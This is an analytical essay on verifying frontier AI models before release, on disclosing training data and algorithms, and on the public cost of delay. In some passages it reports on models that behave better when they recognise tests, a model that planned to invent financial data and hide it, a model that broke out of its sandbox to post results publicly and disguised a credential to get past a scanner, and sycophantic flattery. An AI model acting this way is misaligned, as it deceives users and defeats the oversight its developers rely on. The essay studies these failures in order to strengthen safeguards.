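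The number of tests is a bigger obstacle for AI agents, which may work on a task for hours. If each test takes an hour, three million tests would take about 340 years to run one after another. A company can run many at once, but people or software must still examine three million hours of activity to decide whether the agent did anything wrong.

The formula also assumes that every test is independent, but testers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of situations. Suppose they write 1,000 versions of each of 3,000 situations. If the model responds to all versions of a situation in the same way, the three million tests count as only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

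The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive in use. Attackers deliberately break this assumption, since they can find a request that works and send it repeatedly. Ordinary conversations differ from tests too. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that developers can miss problems if they test a model with one prompt at a time or only count how often it refuses. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context.

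More tests of the same kind cannot fix this. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a measurement's reliability (its consistency) from its validity (how accurately it reflects what people want to measure). A million single-prompt tests could be highly reliable and still have little validity for long conversations. Kasirzadeh adds that a catastrophe might come from several models together, or from one model inside a larger system, so testing each model alone could miss it.

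Tests are better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, because no number of passed tests proves that failures are impossible. A few serious failures can be enough to stop a release. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor.

### Models that recognise tests

Random sampling cannot solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually detect it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that awareness of a test made models less likely to misbehave covertly.

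An example with invented rates shows how this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 10 per cent when it does not. If it recognised the test in 2 per cent of cases, testers would measure misbehaviour in 9.8 per cent. If it recognised the test in 20.6 per cent, they would measure 8.1 per cent, and at 90 per cent they would measure only 1.9 per cent. The model would appear to have improved, although its behaviour in real use had stayed the same.

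At the level of test awareness Apollo and OpenAI found, the distortion in this example is modest, and the tests still reveal most of the problem. But models may be aware of tests more often than their written reasoning shows, because they can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and, The Indian Express reports, to set thresholds for awareness that would block progress. Under this approach, the safety case also has to prove the quality of the test.

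Capability tests can also mislead. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. If a rule required extra safeguards above a certain time horizon, whether the model needed them could depend on which figure was used.

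The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes the same problem. According to Sharma, the report notes that models may perform safely in controlled tests yet behave differently in use, and that reliable testing before deployment has become more complex as systems grow more capable.

Published incidents can show that a kind of failure exists, but rarely how common it is. OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour in September 2026, including one about a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company said the reports did not indicate how often its models behave this way. A safety case must include that frequency, or an argument that the safeguards would catch such behaviour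 whenever it occurs.

### Faults that appear in use

Critics of delay can argue that if some faults appear only when people use a model, a developer that waits for complete evidence from tests will never release it. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is a useful test of this argument because OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May 2025 of what went wrong.

The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests, safety evaluations and hands-on sessions with expert testers. It had also given the update to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt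 slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later suggested that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

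General use revealed this fault quickly, but testing before the launch might also have revealed it. The expert testers had already noticed something, and researchers had been measuring sycophancy in language models since at least 2022, so OpenAI could have tested for it. The trial with real users was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Exposure to users helps only if the developer checks for the relevant faults. OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it hosted the model itself.

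A later case gives the argument better support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on difficult problems for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. In one task, it was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another task, the new model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

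OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions, since each step can look harmless alone. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

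The replay is evidence that the safeguards improved, but a small set of cases cannot show that the failure rate is low. If the replay had contained 50 situations with no serious misses, for instance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 per cent on that rate. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour in the replay. Results from one setting may not apply to another. The day after OpenAI published this account, it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face during its cybersecurity tests.

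OpenAI learned something from using the long-running model that its existing tests had not shown, and it did so without releasing the model to the public. Like Fisher and Hanemann's exploratory drilling, this supports taking a limited step, in this case careful internal use followed by more testing. A deployment ban that also covered internal use would have prevented OpenAI from learning this way, unless the rule counted monitored use as testing.

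Even limited use can have permanent effects. OpenAI closed the public post quickly, but other people had already seen its method for training small models faster and used it in their own entries to a programming contest. Sharing that method did no harm, but if the post had contained customers' data or a working cyberattack, closing it would not have solved the problem.

Some faults, such as the effects of years of use on pupils, will not show up in internal use or short trials. Probably only release will reveal them. Whether this justifies release depends on how bad the fault could be and whether the developer can withdraw the model in time.

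### The rising relative cost of checking

Checking may also become more expensive relative to the work that AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this with two costs. Simplified, they are:

Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

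If computing power increases tenfold and nothing else changes, the cost to automate falls by 90 per cent while the cost to verify stays the same, so checking the work becomes ten times as expensive relative to producing it. More experienced experts can judge faster, but they can also charge more. Catalini and colleagues also expect there to be fewer such experts, because AI takes over the junior work in which people used to gain experience.

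Some faults in a model take much longer to appear than others. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House has asked companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Testers cannot directly observe an effect in that time if it takes a year to appear, however many of them the government employs.

Catalini and colleagues accept that machines can do some of the checking cheaply once people have reduced it to a measurement, such as an automatic test of a piece of code. But they warn that using AI to verify AI in general creates false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. OpenAI's replay suggests that automated monitoring can still help a good deal. The warning applies more to a safety case in which AI systems wrote the tests, graded the answers and monitored the model, with no independent check of any of these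 steps.

The economists' argument is about checking the work of AI agents across the economy, so it applies only indirectly to the deployment proposal, and they do not estimate the cost of verifying a frontier model. A developer tests a model once and may then serve millions of customers, so it can spread the cost widely. But if models can do longer and more varied tasks each year, there is also more behaviour to check. A rule requiring complete verification would then cause longer delays over time unless spending on verification keeps up. Companies would also have a growing incentive to skip the checks.

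### Safe for what use, and for how long?

Nobody can verify that a model is safe in every use, for every user and at every future date. Tests cover only some situations, attackers will invent others, and some effects take years to appear. Semafor's columnist writes that there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as "safe", partly because people use the technology in every industry and partly because safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes.

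Verification can be sufficient for a narrower claim, however. Feakins and colleagues use a definition that limits a safety case to a given context, and OpenAI says it judges whether its protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. A finding might read: "This version of the model, offered as a hosted chatbot with these safeguards, is below the stated risk level for the next six months." A new finding would be needed if the developer changed the model, gave it new tools or opened it to new users, or if someone discovered a weakness that contradicted an assumption in the safety case.

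On this reading, verification is complete when every claim in the safety case for the stated use has adequate evidence and someone independent of the developer has accepted the case. The proposal would still delay models whose safety cases have gaps, but it would no longer require proof that nothing can go wrong. Existing methods may not be able to meet even this standard for the worst risks. If the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, testing alone cannot show that a model stays within that limit, so the case has to rely on strong arguments that the model lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe or that no single failure could lead to one.

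A safety finding that depends on a stated use, safeguards and period does not work for a model with open weights, because the developer cannot hold users to those conditions. Verifying that such a model is safe would require evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability even after other people have retrained it and connected it to new tools, including tools that do not exist yet.

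## What it means to disclose data and algorithms

Outsiders can check a safety case only if the developer shows them the evidence behind it, but "disclose the data and algorithms" can mean anything from posting a one-page summary to handing over every training file. A workable rule has to specify what the developer discloses and to whom.

### Kinds and recipients of disclosure

| What a developer can disclose | What others could learn from it | Main objection to publishing it |
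|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Where the training material came from | Copyright owners could use the list to sue |
| The data themselves | Whether they contain test questions, private details or dangerous instructions | Publication would spread that material further |
| Filtering rules | What the developer tried to remove before training | People could learn how to get material past the filter |
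| Training code | What the training rewards, and whether the code has errors | Competitors could copy it |
| Training settings | The model's size and the computing power behind it | Competitors could copy them |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, and how it responds to retraining | Anyone could run the model without its safeguards |
| Test results | What the model did, and what the testers never tried | Some details would help attackers |

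The proposal covers the first five rows. These objections are strongest when companies disclose to the general public. A regulator can keep secrets and punish a company that lies, but it may lack the staff to examine what it receives. Outside evaluators may have the skills, but they often see only what the company allows.

Even disclosures of a single item can vary widely in detail. A developer that has trained a model on ten million web pages about medicine could describe them as "publicly available data", name the main websites, list every page or provide the text. All four count as data transparency, but a doctor who wanted to know whether the model was trained on a retracted study would need the list or the text.

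*Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, strongly influenced the practice of documenting data in a standard form. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should and should not use it for, and who maintains it.

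The creator of a set of skin photographs can use a datasheet to warn a hospital that the set includes few dark-skinned patients, without publishing anyone's photograph. But the creator also answers the datasheet's questions, and a reader without the data cannot check the answers. Some of the questions are also hard to answer for a language model's training data. For example, nobody can tell whether each person mentioned in trillions of words from the web agreed to be included.

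### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content. Under Article 53, anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the material used to train it. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission published a template in July 2025. It asks for:

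- the types of data and their approximate size
- the main public datasets, and whether the provider licensed private ones
- the most heavily used websites, meaning the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content collected (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether the provider used customers' data or text generated by other AI models
- the steps taken to respect copyright owners' objections and remove illegal content.

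Some of these answers can be very broad. One of the template's size bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two providers could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other. An author can learn that a company collected text from a particular website, but not whether it collected her novel.

The Act requires providers to keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators, covering a model's architecture, training methods and data, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, and it can also restrict a model's access to the market. Providers must publish the public summary by the time a model goes on sale, so EU law already ties one kind of disclosure to release, but nobody has to approve the summary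 first.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they make a new system or a substantial modification available to Californians. The requirement also covers systems released since January 2022. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. It sets no penalty of its own and does not require anyone to check the summary before release.

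Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, that forcing it to disclose it would take its property without compensation and violate its freedom of speech, and that the law was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown in enough detail that compliance would reveal its secrets. The ruling did not settle how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and a summary vague enough to protect the secrets would give the public very little information.

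Other state laws focus on safety practices rather than training data. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Illinois goes further on verification. From 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

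### What companies have published

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the most systematic record of what companies disclose voluntarily. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers on 100 criteria, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model, and gave one point for each criterion a developer met. The "upstream" criteria covered the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the "model" criteria covered its capabilities, risks and evaluations, and the "downstream" criteria covered matters such as distribution and usage policies.

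The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. Scores also partly reflect how much work a company puts into the exercise. Seven of the thirteen companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Those seven scored considerably higher.

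Companies still differ widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the two lowest scorers shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that mainly sell to businesses about five times as many points, on average, as the other nine on its upstream questions. This may be because business customers ask where the data came from before they sign a contract, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that. If so, secrecy about data is partly a choice, since IBM answered the questions and stayed in business.

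A company can earn a point for disclosure without giving much detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for explaining how it acquired its data. Anthropic had written that it trained Claude 4 on public internet data up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. This identifies the kinds of sources but would not help anyone find a particular document. A company's total score also does not measure how dangerous its model is.

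### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy has come closest to keeping a chatbot off the market until its developer disclosed more. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It gave four main reasons:

- OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
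- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

The Garante also cited a data breach ten days earlier that exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

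In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted, most of it due by the end of the month. The company had to publish a notice explaining how and why it processed personal data to train its models. It had to base that processing on consent or legitimate interest rather than on its contract with users. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected or erased. Users would have to confirm their age as soon as the service returned, and a fuller age check and a public information campaign could follow later.

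ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, and added an objection form and an age question. It told the Garante that correcting errors was not technically possible for the time being, so it offered to erase false information instead.

The Garante kept investigating and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had not reported the 2023 breach to the Garante and had no proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

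Italy's order shows that a regulator can get disclosures from a large AI company quickly when access to a market depends on them. But OpenAI's disclosures were mostly about privacy. The company did not have to publish its training data or algorithms, or show that the model was safe in other ways. The new notices contained almost no information about whether ChatGPT might help with a cyberattack, for example.

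### What disclosure adds to safety

People with access to a model's training data can check whether a safety test is reliable. If the test questions were in that data, the model may have memorised the right answers. Suppose testers send a model 200 harmful requests, half of which appeared in its training data with a suitable refusal. The model refuses all 100 of those but only 90 of the others. The testers would measure a failure rate of 5 per cent, although the model fails on 10 per cent of the requests it has not seen.

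*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that a bug left some test material in the model's training data and that retraining it would have cost too much. OpenAI's researchers could measure the effect on test scores because they had the training data, while outsiders with access only to the model would have had to guess.

Access to the data also lets people look for harmful material. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an open dataset of links to about five billion images, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had already used parts of the dataset to train image generators. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version. An outsider found the problem because the dataset was public, but anyone else could have used the same links to find the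 images.

For open-weight models, the strongest safety argument for disclosure may come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered out text that could help someone develop a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after training, and it did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

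This is close to the evidence that an open-weight safety case needs. To rely on it, an evaluator would have to see the filter and sample the data that got through. However, models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might look up what it had never learned.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should see more than a model's outputs. An auditor who can only send prompts may never find one that gets past a safeguard. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for weaknesses far more efficiently, examine what happens inside the model and retrain it to see whether a hidden capability emerges. The paper also recommends giving auditors the training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which can help them decide where to look.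 Companies would not have to publish this material, since auditors could work on the company's premises or through a secure connection.

Most objections to disclosure are about publication. Publishing training data would further spread the personal details they contain. Training data also include copyrighted works, so a full list of sources could bring expensive lawsuits. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The risk of such lawsuits gives developers a financial reason for secrecy that is unrelated to safety, and authors may reasonably see it as a reason for more disclosure.

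Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the information that helps a competitor may also help someone build a dangerous model. Anthropic defended its redactions to a METR report in November 2026 on both grounds. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted without seeing the redacted text.

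Fully disclosing data filters would have a similar drawback. A list of the documents removed to keep information about biological weapons out of a model's training data would help someone who wanted to build such a weapon. An evaluator could check the removed documents in confidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 some companies began to disclose more to a few outsiders, called embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies with access to their systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to examine that information and tell the public what they conclude.

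Among outside evaluators, METR has the deepest access at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Since a model's architecture is part of its algorithms, even this arrangement doesn't disclose everything the proposal literally requires.

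Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact details and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level |

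An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. If an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, readers cannot know whether the company removed a critical finding.

An assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026 shows what deeper access can reveal. In August, Anthropic had said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and saying the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

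In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this risk. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the acceleration figure was to that threshold.

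The public still had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say this and to describe the kinds of evidence withheld, which is considerably better than silent redaction because readers then know which conclusions they cannot check.

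OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

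OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. The blogger thezvi argues that the November agreements do not meet this pledge, because the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a first step.

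The companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises concerns about independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work but does accept free use of the companies' models.

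Disclosure to a government alone would avoid some of these conflicts, but it can be even harder for outsiders to check. Under a US executive order from 2026, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard for choosing those models and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake, and recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

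Evaluators sometimes need to keep their test questions secret too, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, which keeps the questions usable for testing later models.

### A condition of release or a separate duty

Making disclosure a condition of release puts more pressure on a developer than a later penalty does. OpenAI met the Garante's main demands within a month of losing the Italian market. The fine came more than a year and a half after the order, and a court overturned it. A developer also has less reason to cooperate once its product is on sale.

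Requiring every kind of disclosure before deployment would delay some models without making anyone safer. For example, a chatbot could be held back because its developer's list of licensed photo archives was incomplete, even though that list has no bearing on whether the chatbot can help someone build a weapon.

Requiring disclosure before release makes more sense where the safety case depends on the material to be disclosed. If a developer claims that filtering the training data left its model with little information about viruses, an evaluator should see the filter and the data before release. If the case rests on a set of tests, the evaluator should be able to search the training data for the test questions. Summaries for copyright owners and people concerned about privacy can have their own deadlines and fines.

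Some risks also call for disclosure when no release is planned. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic by studying how the company used AI internally, and a rule that applied only at release might not have prompted anyone to look. Partly for this reason, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which draws on non-public information from several companies, is designed to be repeated periodically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), now proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation. At present, a company can still end the arrangement if it doesn't like the evaluators' questions.

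## What the public loses while a model is withheld

### Calculating the cost of delay

If a safe and useful model stays on its developer's computers for three months, people lose the help it would have given them in that time. They do not lose everything the model can do, because they carry on with whatever they used before. The cost of delay is therefore:

Cost of delay = (weekly benefit of the new model − weekly benefit of the best available alternative) × weeks of delay

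The alternative to a withheld model may be an older model, a competitor's model, ordinary software or doing the work by hand. In an invented example, the first model able to draft discharge letters saves a group of hospitals 1,000 hours of staff time a week compared with typing them, and its successor saves 1,200. The table shows the staff time lost by withholding each model for 12 weeks.

| Model withheld | Best alternative | Extra hours saved a week | Cost of delay |
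|---|---|---|---|
| The first model | Typing the letters | 1,000 | 12,000 hours |
| Its successor | The first model | 200 | 2,400 hours |
| Its successor, if a competitor releases an equally good model after 4 weeks | The first model, then the competitor's | 200 for 4 weeks, then none | 800 hours |

The public loses five times as much from a delay to the first model of its kind as from an equal delay to its successor. Most new language models are successors, so the public usually loses only the difference between two versions. That difference can still be large for some people, such as speakers of a rare language that the older model cannot read, for whom the new model is the first of its kind.

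The formula also counts the full benefit from the first day, but people take time to adopt a new tool. If the next model will replace this one on a fixed date, a late launch leaves less time before the replacement. Even a short delay then loses the public the final weeks, when use would have been highest, rather than the first weeks, when few people would have used the model.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

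The most direct evidence of what people lose without a chatbot comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was offline from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after the data protection order. The order came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the economy, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once.

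Three of the studies used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They are *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Programmers | Countries compared with Italy | Period |
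|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before the ban and two after, for the main result |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, four weeks after |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers were about 50 per cent less likely to publish a new version of their software in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. The effect then disappeared, and it was limited to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of programmers' activity did not change significantly.

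The two economists thought people had spent those days getting around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent.

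The 2024 paper, which replaced the earlier one, reached a different result. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than four times as many programmers, used different measures of output, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' work. Programmers did close fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and requests. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4 per cent.

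Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted more of their code. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an analysis that found 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions incorrect. They also mention that ChatGPT may have distracted these programmers.

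Bonabi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4 per cent, counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to shared projects. It also reduced their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's work rose by 9.6 per cent. In their data, ChatGPT increased novices' output the most.

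The studies may disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. A study of four working days can measure the disruption of losing a tool but not whether projects finish later as a result. A sixteen-week study is better for that, but it also leaves more time for unrelated events in Italy to affect the results. The estimates also depend on statistical choices. When Kreitmeir and Raschky removed their adjustment for existing trends, Italian programmers as a whole appeared slightly more productive during the ban.

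If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the loss was modest. A 6.4 per cent fall over 20 working days equals about one and a quarter days of work per programmer. This average includes programmers who never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it probably lost more.

People also lost less because they had alternatives. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available, and many people could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard, but Bard did not launch in Europe until July, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

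#### Firms and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues compared the stock performance of 228 listed Italian firms with that of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in Britain, matched by size, profitability and industry. During the ban, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, did 8.7 per cent worse than the comparison implied. Younger and smaller firms also did worse than older and larger ones, by about 7 per cent. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

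The 8.7 per cent is too large to reflect only four weeks without ChatGPT. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, and losing one tool for a month is unlikely to destroy a twelfth of them. The shares also did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have made investors less confident in these firms' long-term prospects, perhaps because they feared further regulation. If so, part of the loss came from surprise and uncertainty, which a rule with published conditions could reduce.

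The same researchers also studied 177 financial analysts who covered 112 Italian firms. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy, judging by their office telephone numbers. The researchers compared Italian and foreign analysts of the same firm, so changes in the firm itself could not explain a difference between them. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. In the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which usually means traders are less sure what a share is worth.

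This evidence concerns a tool that people already had. Losing a familiar tool forces people to reorganise their work, which waiting for a new model does not, so the Italian results may overstate the loss from withholding an unreleased model. They may also understate it, because a VPN cannot give anyone access to an unreleased model. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also much weaker than the models of 2026. The studies are better evidence that a month's delay causes a measurable loss than of how large that loss would be today.

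### Slow approval of medicines

Drug regulation has a much longer record of both mistakes, allowing harmful products and holding back useful ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and the wait causes the "drug lag" that Sunstein described.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an early and influential study of a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that a new medicine worked, in addition to the existing safety review. After the law passed, the number of new medicines reaching the US market fell by more than half. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from the missing medicines than they saved by avoiding useless ones. Other economists later noted that the number of new medicines had fallen in Britain too, so the US law could not explain the whole decline.

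The scandal that led to the 1962 law shows what a delay can prevent. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. A company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, but an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. The United States had few cases, mostly from trial samples that doctors gave patients.

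Frances Kelsey's caution about thalidomide was justified, but much of the decisive evidence came from countries that had not waited. A country that waits while others go ahead can learn from their experience at little risk to itself. If an AI model is withheld everywhere, nobody gains that experience, and the information has to come from tests.

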